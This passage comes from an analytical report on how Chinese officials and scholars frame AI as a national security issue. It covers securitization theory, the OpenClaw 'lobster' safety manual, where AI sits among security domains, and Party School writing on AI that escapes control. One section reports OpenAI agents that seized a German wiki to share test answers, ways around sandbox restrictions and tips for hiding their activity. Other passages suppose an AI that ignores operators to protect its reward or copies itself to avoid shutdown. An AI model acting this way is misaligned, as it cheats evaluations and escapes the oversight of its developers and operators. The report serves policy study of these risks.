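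Li thinks research has fallen behind practice. In her view, work on protecting national security in AI had made some progress by 2024, but scholars had not yet organized it or argued for it properly, and there were too few analytical frameworks to guide it. She tries to supply one by combining national security theory with what is known about governing new technologies. Her abstract names no particular danger from AI, so the framework would apply as readily to data leaks as to loss of control over an AI system.

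### Securitization in the usual sense

Most scholars of international relations use "securitization" differently. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory, a political leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the leader can take emergency measures that people would otherwise resist. The theory explains how an issue becomes a security matter through what people say about it and how others respond, whether or not the threat is real.

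Researchers have applied this version to AI in the United States and China. In *Confrontation or Dialogue*, Du (2019), who teaches at Taiwan's National Defense University, examined how official American documents on AI use phrases about national interests, national security and the sources of threats. Du also examined whether friendly countries such as Germany, France and Japan accepted the American view of the threat. Their acceptance matters because, in the usual theory, a claim that nobody accepts does not securitize an issue.

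In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), a study of official Chinese statements, Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, businesses, intellectuals and the public. If Zeng is right, the ministry's WeChat article is an appeal to the public, and Li's paper is an intellectual's response to that mobilisation.

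Li's "sense of security" deals with the subject that interests Zeng and Du, but she treats the link between AI and national security as a fact for researchers to clarify, while Zeng treats it as something the government has a reason to create. Li's "securitization" begins once everyone agrees that there is a threat, which is near the end of the process in the usual theory. Her remedy is to design a process and build capacity, which is ordinary administrative work rather than an emergency measure.

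There is a good argument for Li's approach. However officials came to worry about poisoned data, someone still has to find and remove it, and a theory about political speech is of little help with that. The weakness is that her scheme, at least in outline, has no step at which officials could conclude that something isn't a security matter. Wæver thought societies were usually better off handling problems through normal politics and regarded turning them into security matters as a kind of failure, whereas for Li more securitization means a more capable state.

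This matters more in China than it might elsewhere, because almost any problem can be connected to political security under the holistic national security concept. An official who wanted to treat a biased hiring program as a security issue could easily do so.

### Fu Xiaoqiang's monitoring platform

Building capacity might involve closer coordination between the Party's national security and science commissions, which Fu Xiaoqiang, also of CICIR, calls for. The Party set up the science commission in 2023 to direct science policy. Lau says the purpose is to pool resources so that the centre has more control over industry, universities, finance and companies. The state could then build a big data platform that links the different security fields and uses AI to monitor them in real time, around the clock.

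Without coordination, a body that promotes a technology and one that worries about it can easily work against each other. Coordination would also help with problems that spread from one field to another. For example, officials who watch only the financial markets might see a sudden fall in share prices while those who watch the internet see a fake video, and neither group would know that the video had caused the fall.

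Fu presents AI as a tool of the state, which is close to what Fang Binxing calls AI that assists security. But such a platform would have the same endogenous weaknesses as any other AI system. An enemy who poisoned its data could hide an attack from every department at once, or raise a false alarm in all of them. The platform would also collect a great deal of sensitive material in one place, which is the first danger on the ministry's list.

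### Li Yan's two dangers, 2025

Li returned to the subject in a 2025 interview about technological competition between China and the US, by which time she directed CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reported the interview as a warning from a leading national security think tank. She said that technologies including AI would bring "unprecedented uncertainty to the world", and she singled out two global dangers.

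One danger is that humans lose control of advanced AI systems that learn by themselves. Li noted that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had compared this to pandemics. The newsletter's summary doesn't explain how a system would escape, but continued learning would worsen the problem Liu Yuqing and colleagues raised in 2021, that early tests are a poor guide to later behaviour.

The other danger is that great powers misjudge each other. Governments already find it hard to know what a rival intends, and it becomes harder when neither side knows what a new technology can do. Li argued that without effective crisis management, such a mistake could grow into a confrontation that nobody can control.

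Li presents these as separate dangers, though one could cause the other. If an AI agent belonging to one country broke into another country's power network during a test, the victim would see a foreign attack and might not believe that the agent had acted unprompted. A hotline would help only if both governments had already accepted that such accidents happen.

Li spent much of the interview criticising the United States. She said that Washington had included cognitive warfare in its military planning since 2015, and that AI models with an ideological slant now made these operations subtler and wider-reaching. She compared American policy towards China with earlier efforts to contain the Soviet Union and Japan. She also accused Washington of deregulating at home while conducting technology diplomacy with a small group of allies. She said China responds with self-reliance, openness, international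 cooperation and supervision of risks. Still, she ended by calling the balance between security and development a challenge for the whole world. Her argument requires cooperation with the government she criticises, because crisis management needs an American partner.

Li said in 2024 that securitization should end in the ability to act, and that idea can be applied to her own warning. On 22 September 2025 the standards committee TC260 published guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents. They cover harmful content, data leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks, and sort incidents into four levels. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the most serious level. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, monitor their systems, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents to regulators.

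As AI Safety in China points out, the guidelines do not mention loss of control. By late 2025, China therefore had a procedure for several of the risks on the ministry's 2023 list, but not for the first of Li's two dangers. Parts of the procedure, such as the response teams and reporting channels, would still be useful. Suspending a service is less certain to work because it assumes, as the 2021 ethical norms do, that the system will obey.

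### The "lobster" manual

In March 2026 the ministry turned from AI in general to a single program, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Chinese users call it "lobster" after its red icon, and setting one up "raising a lobster". On 17 March the ministry published a manual on how to "raise lobsters" safely. udn's *OpenClaw爆紅 陸國安部發布「龍蝦」安全養殖手冊* (roughly, "OpenClaw takes off and the mainland's state security ministry issues a 'lobster' manual") and EFE's *China advierte de riesgos de seguridad del popular agente de IA OpenClaw* both describe the manual.

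The program connects a chat app to a large language model and has extensive permissions on the user's computer. It can carry out tasks by itself, including overnight, such as managing files, writing emails and browsing the web. It also stores its user's preferences and can start a task when it detects something relevant.

The ministry named four risks: attackers taking over the computer, data theft, tampering with the user's speech, and software flaws. Most of these arise because users give the agent access to files and accounts, without which it can do little. Anyone who takes over the agent gets the same access and could read private documents or use the agent to spread false information. Attackers can also get in through plug-ins, which users download to give the agent new skills, because a malicious plug-in can get past security controls.

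The ministry advised users to check whether the agent has too many permissions, whether its control panel is open to the internet, whether stored passwords have leaked and where the plug-ins came from. It also advised them to encrypt sensitive data, keep a log of what the agent does and run it in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). etnet adds that users who find a serious problem should disconnect the agent at once.

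The manual followed several other warnings. The industry ministry's vulnerability database had issued one on 5 February, and the national cybersecurity emergency team another in mid-March. Bloomberg had reported that the central government was warning state enterprises and agencies against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen was consulting the public on subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for people who build OpenClaw applications. The Ministry of State Security took a middle position, calling the program an open-source "miracle" and hoping that careful users would turn it into a productive and law-abiding "digital employee".

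The 2023 list already included theft, hacking and false information, but the advice is now much more practical. It also reached a large audience. A later issue of AI Safety in China reports that the phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

The manual also lists a harm that needs no attacker: the agent may destroy its user's data by mistake. The emergency team similarly warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand what its user wants. These accidents are small compared with what Li Yan had in mind, but the ministry's main precaution, running the agent with few permissions inside a virtual machine, would help against both. It limits the damage from a hacker, a misunderstanding or some aim of the agent's own, but only as long as the agent stays inside the virtual machine.

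### Agents on a German website

Six months later, on 17 September 2026, the ministry published a WeChat article about AI agents that had exceeded their limits. The incident was already attracting wide attention, and Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) gives an account of it. Between May and June, a group of OpenAI's agents reportedly took over a German programmers' wiki while carrying out test tasks, turned it into a message board and posted more than 10,000 messages.

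The agents used labels such as "OAI researcher No. 26" to identify one another. They exchanged answers to the test tasks, ways around the restrictions in their operating environments, and advice on hiding their activity, including by using anonymisation tools.

The ministry argued that the situation may still be controllable when a single agent crosses a line, but that AI's safety boundaries have already been breached when a large number of agents find a common meeting place and teach one another to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, because a developer can correct one agent that finds a way round a restriction by chance, but once the method is on a public website, other agents can learn it without rediscovering it.

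In 2023 the ministry had described AI as a tool for thieves, hackers and armies. In this case the agents themselves broke the rules, and the ministry warned that the gap between the technology and its safeguards was quietly widening. The agents belonged to an American company, which no doubt made the story easier for a Chinese security agency to tell. But the restrictions they were learning to avoid were broadly similar to the isolated environments the ministry had recommended to Chinese users in March.

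## Domain or enabler, 2022 to 2026: where AI belongs in the security system

Three state bodies warned Chinese users about OpenClaw in early 2026, each as part of its ordinary work. Whether AI should have its own lead agency depends partly on how it fits into the holistic national security concept. Since about 2022, official lists have included AI as a domain (领域) of national security, alongside food, finance and nuclear safety. Some Chinese writers instead describe it as an enabler (赋能), a technology that strengthens or weakens security in every domain. They rarely criticise the official list directly, but if they are right, listing AI separately misleads officials.

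### How the list grew

In 2014 Xi Jinping named eleven domains of national security: politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information, ecology, resources and nuclear security. The National Security Law of 2015 also has articles on finance, food, outer space, the seabed and the polar regions, and allows the state to add new tasks as the country develops. Xi added biosecurity in February 2020, as the coronavirus spread. AI was not among the sixteen domains in the Education Ministry's guidance later that year.

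AI was added soon afterwards. In November 2021 the Politburo discussed the National Security Strategy for 2021 to 2025 and asked for faster progress in governing biosecurity, cybersecurity, data security and AI security. On 15 April 2022 the Party began distributing a study outline on the holistic concept nationwide. *CPC book lauds holistic view of national security* (Mo, 2022) reports that the Party's Publicity Department and the Central National Security Commission organised the eleven-chapter book. The current list of twenty domains probably dates from this book. It adds finance, food, AI and data to the sixteen that schools were already teaching.

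After that, officials did not always include AI when they listed security domains. In his report to the Party congress of October 2022, which ended about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Xi called for stronger security systems in ten areas, including data, biology and space, but not AI. He did raise the standing of technology in general by adding technological security to military, cultural and social security as a means of guaranteeing the other kinds. The government kept this addition in its white paper of May 2025.

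The government lists all twenty domains in the white paper, with AI nineteenth and data last, and says it will keep adjusting the list as society develops. It denies that such a broad idea of security means seeing threats everywhere, which it accuses other countries of doing. The denial is hard to test because the government does not explain what would keep a subject off the list.

The next addition came within months, in October 2025, when the Party's Central Committee published *中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划的建议* (roughly, "Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan"). It named ten "emerging" domains: cyberspace, data, AI, biology, ecology, nuclear security, space, the deep sea, the polar regions and low altitude, meaning the airspace used by drones and light aircraft. The English summary of Chen Xiangyang's article, *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, calls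 all ten "newly designated", but only low altitude was new. Ecology and nuclear security date from Xi's 2014 speech. "Emerging" is therefore a loose label for domains where the Party wants more capability, and readers can infer little from it about how AI resembles the others.

### What the texts say about AI

The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee in July 2024, adopted a decision on reform that set a specific task for AI security. The table compares its wording with that of the two later texts. The translations are close paraphrases that leave *anquan* untranslated.

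| Text | Heading | What it asks for on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Public safety governance | Establish a system for supervising AI *anquan* |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Internet governance | Improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI |
| White paper, May 2025 | Security in emerging domains | Build a system for supervising and assessing AI *anquan* |
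| White paper, May 2025 | Technological self-reliance | Plan ahead in AI and quantum information |
| Recommendations for the plan, October 2025 | National security capabilities in key domains | Build capabilities in the ten emerging domains, including AI |

The Third Plenum decision puts the supervision of AI in the same paragraph as food and drug safety and biosecurity, which suggests that AI is a hazard for regulators to manage. The preceding paragraph, on the national security system as a whole, calls for "technological empowerment for national security", using the word *funeng* (赋能). The decision therefore gives some support both to treating AI as a security domain and to treating it as an enabler.

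The white paper also treats AI as both an enabler and a domain. Its opening chapter describes space, the deep sea, the polar regions and cyberspace as places where new security problems keep appearing. It discusses AI separately, with quantum technology and biotechnology, as part of a "double-edged" technological revolution that empowers people and brings risks that are hard to predict. The official English edition from the Foreign Languages Press translates *funeng* ("empower") as "equipped us with unprecedented capabilities", which obscures the link to the enabler view. The next chapter includes AI among the twenty domains.

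By October 2025, AI had moved from public safety to the emerging domains. The full plan for 2026 to 2030, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (roughly, "Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan"), has four chapters on national security and social order. One is devoted to economic security, but none of the four chapter titles mentions AI or the emerging domains.

### The argument for a separate domain

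Officials who list AI separately can treat it as a subject with its own risks, rules and responsible bodies. Chen, at CICIR, takes this approach. His account of the five-year plan divides the country's security work into four parts: the national security system, public safety, social governance and the emerging domains. The Central National Security Commission leads the national security system.

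The white paper groups these domains together because, it says, they arise from scientific innovation that has moved ahead of the rules governing it. It therefore calls on officials to anticipate problems, sort them by type and seriousness, and respond quickly. A specialist body can do this better than a ministry that deals with AI only occasionally. Handling the endogenous risks that Fang Binxing described, such as poisoned data, also requires people who understand models, whichever ministry uses the model.

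Adding a subject to the list can lead to legislation. Legislators passed a Biosecurity Law eight months after Xi added biology, and the law set up a national mechanism to coordinate the ministries involved. The Data Security Law of 2021 did something similar for data. In the white paper, the government says it has six systems for data security: graded protection, monitoring and early warning, emergency response, security review, export control and countermeasures against foreign restrictions. The white paper has one sentence on AI, about building supervision, assessment and matching safeguards.

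In October 2025, legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, instead of first passing a comprehensive AI law. This was quicker, and it made sense for a technology that runs on computers and networks. It also suggests that they did not yet think AI needed a complete legal system of its own.

AI is an odd fit with some of the other new-type domains. Space, the deep sea and the polar regions are places, mostly outside national borders, where a country can be present or absent, whereas AI is already in the software that ministries use for routine work such as payroll. Biotechnology is a closer comparison because it is also both a field of research and a source of accidents and weapons. But hospitals and laboratories are easier to find and license than everyone who uses a language model.

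### The argument for an enabler

Zhu Qichao, who directs a think tank on defence technology at the National University of Defense Technology, makes the most detailed case for treating AI as an enabler. His 2025 article *AI Empowerment of National Security*, quoted here from the unofficial English translation, appeared in the academic journal *Frontiers*, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Marxism website reposted it. Zhu rejects two common approaches, "technological instrumentalism", which treats AI as a tool for doing security work more efficiently, and "risk-originalism", which treats AI as a new kind of threat in itself. He thinks neither explains how AI changes the way a state protects itself, and he proposes to look at three things together.

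Zhu writes that AI lets officials combine data from many sources, receive warnings as events happen and watch digital activity as well as physical space. He argues that it can also reduce problems within institutions, where leaders already receive more information than they can absorb, departments filter or withhold facts as reports move upwards, and experts in groups tend to agree with one another. The state must in turn review the algorithms and supervise their use. Zhu also argues that better AI gives a country an advantage over others, while dependence on foreign technology makes it more vulnerable.

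This is a good argument against treating AI as one security domain among twenty. If software affects how leaders learn about a food shortage, a border incident and a bank failure, then AI has changed security in all three domains, even though officials would not classify any of these events as an AI incident. Zhu goes further and expects AI to change what people mean by national security.

Many of his examples come from the American armed forces and their suppliers. He cites Palantir's Gotham system, which joins data from different intelligence agencies, and the American Project Convergence exercises, in which he says AI cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from several hours to less than a minute. These cases show AI making existing work faster, which he calls instrumentalism. He gives much less evidence for the change in institutions, although it is the more original part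 of his article.

Zhu acknowledges that systems with many AI agents may behave unpredictably and that deep neural networks may hide biases. He recommends research into explainable AI and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. He also wants a "negative list" for core areas of national security, which would presumably name prohibited uses. Yet he accepts that AI will act as a "decision-making subject" in some situations, such as blocking a cyberattack automatically. His scheme keeps human supervision as one layer, but people can usually review such split-second decisions only afterwards.

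Other Chinese authors reason in a similar way without offering a general theory. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong ranked the domains by how closely AI is tied to each. Chen Kai, Li Ding, Meng Guozhu and colleagues (2026) examine a single domain, cybersecurity, in *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* (roughly, "AI empowering cyberspace security"). They argue that stealthier and faster-changing AI attacks and the state's demand for better protection are altering how government, research institutes and companies work together. On this view, a cybersecurity domain is still needed, but AI changes who has to do the work.

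### Risks as nodes in a network

Two legal scholars, from Southwest University of Political Science and Law and Guangxi Normal University, object to sorting AI risks into types. In *人工智能发展的系统性风险治理* (roughly, "Governing the systemic risk of AI development"), Zhang Zhenyuan and Zhang Fuli (2024) say that existing work usually names several types of risk, looks for technical answers and appeals to values to justify prevention. They think this work has been useful but lacks a "meta-risk", a basic idea of risk that applies to all the types.

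Without one, they say, researchers have no common measure for comparing a privacy leak with a threat to the political system. Governance also fails to address public safety and national security risks together, and the measures against domestic and foreign dangers are not coordinated. The two scholars use the systems thinking in the holistic concept to define a "systemic risk" of AI development. They trace how it arises at three levels, which they call elements, observation and dynamics.

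Their main proposal is to replace types of risk with "node risks" (节点风险). A node is a point in a network where connections meet. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a city government all rent the same language model from one cloud company. A regulator working by type would record a privacy risk, a financial risk and perhaps a political one, and might send them to three offices. A regulator working by node would treat the shared model as one node, where a fault affects all three institutions. The regulator could compare it with other nodes by asking how many systems depend on it and how quickly they could switch to something else.

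It also follows that regulators should look at how an AI system is connected as well as what it does, since a program that only drafts letters could matter a lot if every ministry used it. They should also combine protecting values with keeping the whole system in balance, so that it can absorb a failure. For the letter-drafting program, that might mean having a second supplier or staff who can still write the letters themselves.

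The approach fits the doctrine well. In the white paper the government warns of risks that spread between domains and accumulate, and it wants to cut the paths by which ordinary problems become political ones. A map of nodes would show officials where those paths are, but drawing it would require knowing which models companies use in their products, and companies may not want to reveal this.

Counting connections can also miss dangerous models. A powerful model still being tested in a laboratory might have no customers and so look harmless on the map. But if it escaped, it could make its own connections, as the OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki reportedly did. The node approach works best for AI that stays where people put it, although regulators could partly correct for this by looking at what a model can do as well as what depends on it.

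### What depends on the choice

If AI is a domain, one body can lead, and it would set the rules, collect incident reports and call in other ministries when necessary. The Party offers a starting point in its recommendations for the plan, where it asks for stronger coordination mechanisms in key domains and for officials to carry out their assigned national security responsibilities. Several bodies could claim the lead role. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services and supervises most of the rules on generative AI, the industry ministry deals with the companies that make the technology, and Matt Sheehan reports that the National Development and Reform Commission coordinates AI policy. A commission responsible for growth might weigh an unsafe model differently from a regulator responsible for online content.

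If AI is an enabler, each ministry deals with AI in its own domain. The energy authorities oversee AI in power stations and the financial regulators oversee trading algorithms, because they know their industries far better than an AI office would. The Central National Security Commission would settle disputes and combine information, much as Fu Xiaoqiang's proposed monitoring platform would. The danger is that ministries would each solve the same technical problem, or each assume that another had solved it.

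Loss of control is the hardest case for the enabler position. A transport ministry can imagine an AI system that crashes cars, and a financial regulator can imagine one that crashes a market. Neither has an obvious reason to study a model that copies itself to avoid shutdown, because such a model has not yet harmed transport or finance. A body responsible for AI itself would find it much harder to say that the problem belonged to someone else, which seems the best reason for keeping AI on the list. Even so, listing AI has not yet made any body responsible for loss of control. The passages on AI in the Third Plenum decision, the white paper and the recommendations do not mention it, and the "supervision" they call for could easily mean checking chatbot answers.

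Whether AI is treated as a separate domain or as an enabler also affects who gets money. A separate domain needs testing laboratories, inspectors and researchers who study how models fail, which is roughly the capacity that Li Yan wants a state to build. An enabler needs customers, and Zhu wants officials to create "scenarios" in which security agencies use AI, so that their demand speeds up the technology's development. In the white paper, the government likewise promises to concentrate state resources on core technologies that security work needs, and to put the results to use. Zhu's university would be well placed to benefit from this, just as regulators would benefit from a separate domain. Neither interest proves an argument wrong, but spending on the use of AI can grow quickly without any increase in spending on checking it.

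### An attack on a power grid

A foreign attacker could use AI to write emails to engineers at a Chinese power company, each in the style of a colleague. If one engineer opened an attachment, the malicious program inside could change its behaviour to look like normal traffic, learn how operators switch the substations, and cut the power to a city. Fang and colleagues had already described AI-driven impersonation and malicious code in 2021, and they expected later attacks to hide by adapting to their surroundings, cooperate with one another and evolve by themselves.

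Under the domain scheme, officials first have to decide which domains the attack on the power system belongs to. The recommendations cover the power system's resilience under the green transition, outside the part on national security. They place major infrastructure and AI together under key domains, and the cleaning up of cyberspace under public safety. China's 2021 regulations already cover this kind of target. The authorities for each industry protect its critical information systems, the police supervise, and the Cyberspace Administration coordinates. An AI agency would be another participant, with little to do while engineers restored the power.

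Before the attack, it could require Chinese developers to test whether their models help people write malicious code, though this would not stop an attacker with a foreign model. Afterwards, it could work out how the program had adapted and warn the railways and water companies, which might face the same method next. An energy regulator has less reason to do that.

Under the enabler scheme, this is an attack on the energy supply that AI has made faster and harder to detect, and the answer is to give the grid's defenders AI as well. Zhu describes three systems they would use. One learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when a command is unusual. Another uses a graph neural network, a type of model suited to networks, to find weak points and predict how a failure would spread between substations. A third isolates the damage and redirects resources automatically. In the example,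 the grid might disconnect two substations and keep the hospitals supplied before an operator had read the first alarm.

Zhu acknowledges that this protection creates a new weakness, because operators come to depend on software they cannot fully explain. An attacker might feed it false readings so that it cuts off the wrong district. The power company, the software supplier and the official who approved the system could then each blame the others. Under the enabler scheme, the energy authorities would have to settle the dispute, although it would mainly be about how the model works.

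A regulator who applied the node argument to the grid would look first at the control software, because pumps, hospitals, mobile phone masts and payment systems all fail when it fails. The regulator might then spend money on manual switches and backup generators, which help whether a blackout is caused by a foreign attack, a storm or a software fault. They would also shorten the blackout, giving the Party less reason to fear that angry residents would turn a technical failure into a political one.

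Suppose instead that nobody attacked the grid, but its own AI system began to ignore operators' commands because obeying them lowered the score it had learned to maximise. The energy authorities would probably record an equipment fault, and the police would look for an intruder and find none. If the same supplier had sold the system to a dozen provinces, someone would then need to check whether the systems in the other provinces were about to do the same thing. An AI security agency could take charge of that immediately if its duties included this task.

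## Party School writing for officials, 2023 to 2026

Chinese officials, including those who would have to respond if operators lost control of a power grid, learn much of what the Party expects of them at the Central Party School or its provincial and local counterparts. They read three kinds of text about AI there, which differ greatly in authority. Teaching material sets out what the leadership has decided. Essays in *Study Times* (学习时报), the Central Party School's newspaper, suggest how to apply those decisions. Academic articles by the schools' staff and students have no authority beyond the strength of their arguments.

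### What officials have to read

Teaching material takes its authority from Xi's words, and Party School courses start from the same speeches that universities study. On 29 July 2026 the Party committee of Jishou University in Hunan studied the speech Xi had given twelve days earlier at the World AI Conference. The study packet, labelled "internal material", lists the speech under the "first agenda item", the opening part of a meeting that Party committees set aside for the leadership's latest words. Xi asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think, and how to guarantee *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions. He put these to the international community as open questions, so a committee member would not learn from them what to do if a system stopped obeying.

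In May 2025, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) issued its staff and students a study guide with compulsory and optional texts. Eleven of the twelve compulsory items are Xi's speeches, articles or activities, including the Politburo's April session on AI. Three essays on AI are optional. One, by Gao Wen, argues for speed and urges readers to seize AI's historic opportunity. The guide leaves out Gao's warnings about AI, although he co-authored the 2021 paper by Liu Yuqing and colleagues on AI that escapes human control, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes as an early sign that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks.

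Some compulsory texts do give officials duties concerning AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a Politburo session in February 2025 placed AI under public security, along with natural disasters, workplace accidents, and food and drug safety, and favoured preventing harm in advance. Under the government's revised emergency plan, released that week, officials are to monitor AI risks as well as animal epidemics and financial anomalies. County emergency officials therefore have a reason to ask what an AI emergency would look like.

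### Li Chunyan on AI and propaganda

Essays in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Party's main school, are not binding, but publication there signals to officials that the school considers the ideas suitable for them. After ChatGPT's release, the newspaper published a commentary by Li Chunyan on AI-generated content and international propaganda. Li expected such content to bring "profound changes" to international communication, according to Cai's South China Morning Post report, *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’*. Li therefore considered understanding and using the technology behind ChatGPT important to China's national strength and its international "discourse right", or discursive power.

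Li advised propaganda officials to pay more attention to what such programs produce and to use them to guide international opinion. Li also said Chinese media should check the content more strictly, to make up for what Li called its "value defects". This advice extended Xi's 2019 instruction to the Politburo to use AI in gathering, producing and distributing news and to make algorithms follow the Party's mainstream values.

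The two halves of the advice conflict, because an office that uses AI to publish ten times as many articles loses most of the speed if it checks them all by hand. The risk Li describes is also a narrow one, that a machine will publish the wrong message in China's name.

### Advice from 2025 and 2026

Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei (2025), at the Henan provincial Party School, give officials a longer list of ideological dangers in *人工智能时代主流意识形态传播中的风险及其化解路径* (roughly, "Risks in spreading mainstream ideology in the AI era"). They warn that AI may leave official ideology unheard, distorted, neglected, distrusted or ineffective. The Chinese terms for all five begin with the character *shi* (失, "lose"). *Shikong* (loss of control) also begins with it but is not on the list.

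Wang and Yuan say these risks are hard to notice, contain, identify or predict. They advise officials to strengthen Party leadership, follow socialist core values, master the technology, improve the supply of content and complete the relevant laws. This is standard Party advice for most ideological problems. Officials would still need some sign of the risks to look for, such as fewer people reading official explanations to the end.

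Wang Yukai of the Central Party School, a former member of the state's expert committee on informatisation, looks beyond propaganda. Wang Yukai (2026), in *全球AI治理面临的共同议题及应对策略* (roughly, "Common issues in global AI governance and how to respond"), identifies six problems:

- rules that lag behind the technology
- algorithms nobody can explain
- incomplete laws
- poor coordination among the parties involved
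- competition over international rules
- a widening digital divide

Wang Yukai wants China to improve its overall planning, standards and technical cooperation, and other countries' access to AI. All six problems are failures of governance, so more and better governance is the natural answer. The article's abstract doesn't mention AI that resists its operators, which does not fit easily into such a list.

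Zhang Hui and Ji Hongmei (2025), who work at a university, wrote for lower-level officials in the journal of the Tianjin Party School, a few months before it published Wang Yukai's article. They discuss AI in grassroots governance, the level at which residents deal with the state directly, and are concerned with people who struggle with digital services. An elderly resident whose benefit claim an automated system has rejected might be one of them. Zhang and Ji recommend rules that are strict in some places and flexible in others, data sharing among government bodies, public participation and technical protection for the AI itself. Of these authors' advice, theirs is the easiest for a township official to act on.

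### A Chernobyl for AI

Weng Chunlu, the doctoral student who used a cleaning robot to show how a badly specified goal can go wrong, addresses the danger that the other Party School authors leave out. He studies national security policy and law. His article, supported by a major state grant for research on national security law, appeared in *China Soft Science* (中国软科学) in June 2025. However, it is an academic article that officials are not required to study.

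Weng starts from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that modernisation is "reflexive" and produces its own obstacles. Nuclear power, for example, brought both electricity and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Weng thinks AI could have its own "Chernobyl accident", and he says earlier research has not considered extreme risk in this way because it treats AI as an ordinary social problem. That is unfair to some earlier research, including Wang Yanyu's 2020 article on strong AI. Weng's 32 references include neither that article nor the 2021 paper by Liu Yuqing and colleagues.

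He uses Chernobyl mainly to convey scale and does not discuss what went wrong there. Such comparisons can mislead. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai argue that people who group AI and nuclear technology as "disruptive" overlook how differently the two work and affect the world. A reactor stays in one place, for instance, but anyone with a copy of a model can run it in another country.

Weng could also have drawn a more useful lesson from the accident. The operators had disabled safety systems for a test and did not know about a dangerous flaw in the reactor that Soviet specialists had seen years before. The equivalent in AI would be a laboratory that switches off safeguards for an evaluation without knowing that a similar test has already gone wrong at another laboratory. This is a strong argument for making developers report near misses to one another, which Weng does not propose.

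### Black swans, grey rhinos and four stages

Weng expects AI risks to include both "black swans," sudden crises that nobody foresaw, and "grey rhinos," visible dangers that grow while people ignore them. Officials know both terms because Xi told provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School in January 2019 to guard against both. Concordia AI reported that Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, used "grey rhino" to describe unrestrained international competition in AI at Davos in January 2025.

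Weng's black swans include a self-driving car that misreads a road sign and a medical system that makes a fatal mistake nobody can trace. His grey rhinos include racial bias in face recognition, which companies tolerate because it is profitable and everyone else tolerates because they are used to it. All of these are far smaller in scale than Chernobyl. Engineers also expect a self-driving car to misread a sign sooner or later, even if they cannot say when.

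Weng attributes the danger to two features of AI. The first is a gap in understanding between people and AI. AI finds patterns in more data than any person could read, so a doctor may not see why it treats a rare symptom as decisive. Since people will not be able to avoid AI, Weng expects them to waver between obeying it blindly and distrusting it. The second is that AI decisions can be irreversible. A car may recognise a pedestrian, work out a path and brake within a tenth of a second, which leaves no time for a human to correct for a faulty sensor. A learning system can then keep repeating its first mistake.

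According to Weng, governments manage ordinary risks in two stages, which he calls process and result. While a risk is developing, officials decide whether to step in, and the law lets them do so once they can expect harm, even if it is not certain. They then choose measures to limit the result, usually starting with forceful ones and later using others to repair the damage to people's rights. Weng thinks this neglects whoever or whatever caused the risk, and what happens after the harm. He therefore proposes four stages: actor, process, result and later process.

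One of his examples, a medical AI trained on biased data, shows what the extra stages could add. Under "actor", officials would ask what kind of system it is and who supplied the data. They would then trace how the error affected doctors' decisions ("process") and harmed patients ("result"). Under "later process", they would check whether the wrong diagnoses were still in hospital records, where the next model might learn from them. An investigation that ended with compensation would miss those records.

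Weng is unclear about who the actor is. When he criticises the two-stage approach, he means the researchers and companies whose work creates a risk. In his own model, he mostly means the AI system and its opacity. Officials need to know which he means, because companies respond to penalties and software needs testing.

His remedies at each step reflect both meanings. For the step from actor to process, he wants independent auditors who can trace a system's decisions without publishing the company's source code, and a display that shows users what the AI is about to do. For the step from process to result, he wants preventive controls, including those for the worst case. For the later process, he considers burdens on future generations and proposes an energy tax on wasteful systems, a fund to retrain displaced workers, and a minimum share of human teachers in kindergartens. These may be good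 policies, but they have little to do with a sudden catastrophe.

### Planning for AI that escapes

Weng's worst case is that AI breaks out of human control and brings down society's values, its science and technology, and its social order together. This is a much bigger event than loss of control as the term is normally used, since a system can stop obeying without ruining a society. He tells planners to treat it as a threat that is certain to happen and not as a statistical long shot. They should also assume that the system goes on getting worse after it crosses the safety threshold. He proposes six controls:

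- **Monitoring of the AI's reasoning.** Software would continuously scan how the system reaches decisions, as well as what it produces.
- **A built-in ethics check.** The system could not act without passing it. A medical AI, for example, would have to assess what its advice meant for human dignity.
- **Physical cut-offs.** Important systems would have a separate device, independent of the algorithm, that trips like a circuit breaker.
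- **Capability grading.** Models that can write code by themselves would be high-risk and face a monthly audit. The owner of a robot that can act physically would pay a deposit in proportion to the most damage it could do.
- **An international shutdown link.** If any region detected an extreme risk, it could force a freeze on particular functions of similar systems worldwide until an assessment had cleared them.
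- **Lifelong liability.** A development team would remain responsible for its system's extreme behaviour for life.

Weng also proposes backups for everyday use. A city run by the latest software would keep a simple offline version for water and electricity, and developers would have to offer at least three technically different safeguards for each point of risk. At the end he suggests that people in vital fields should live entirely without AI, so that it could never learn how they think. He admits that this sounds like science fiction. The idea comes from the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, who keep their plans from an enemy by never speaking of them.

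### Budgeting for a certainty

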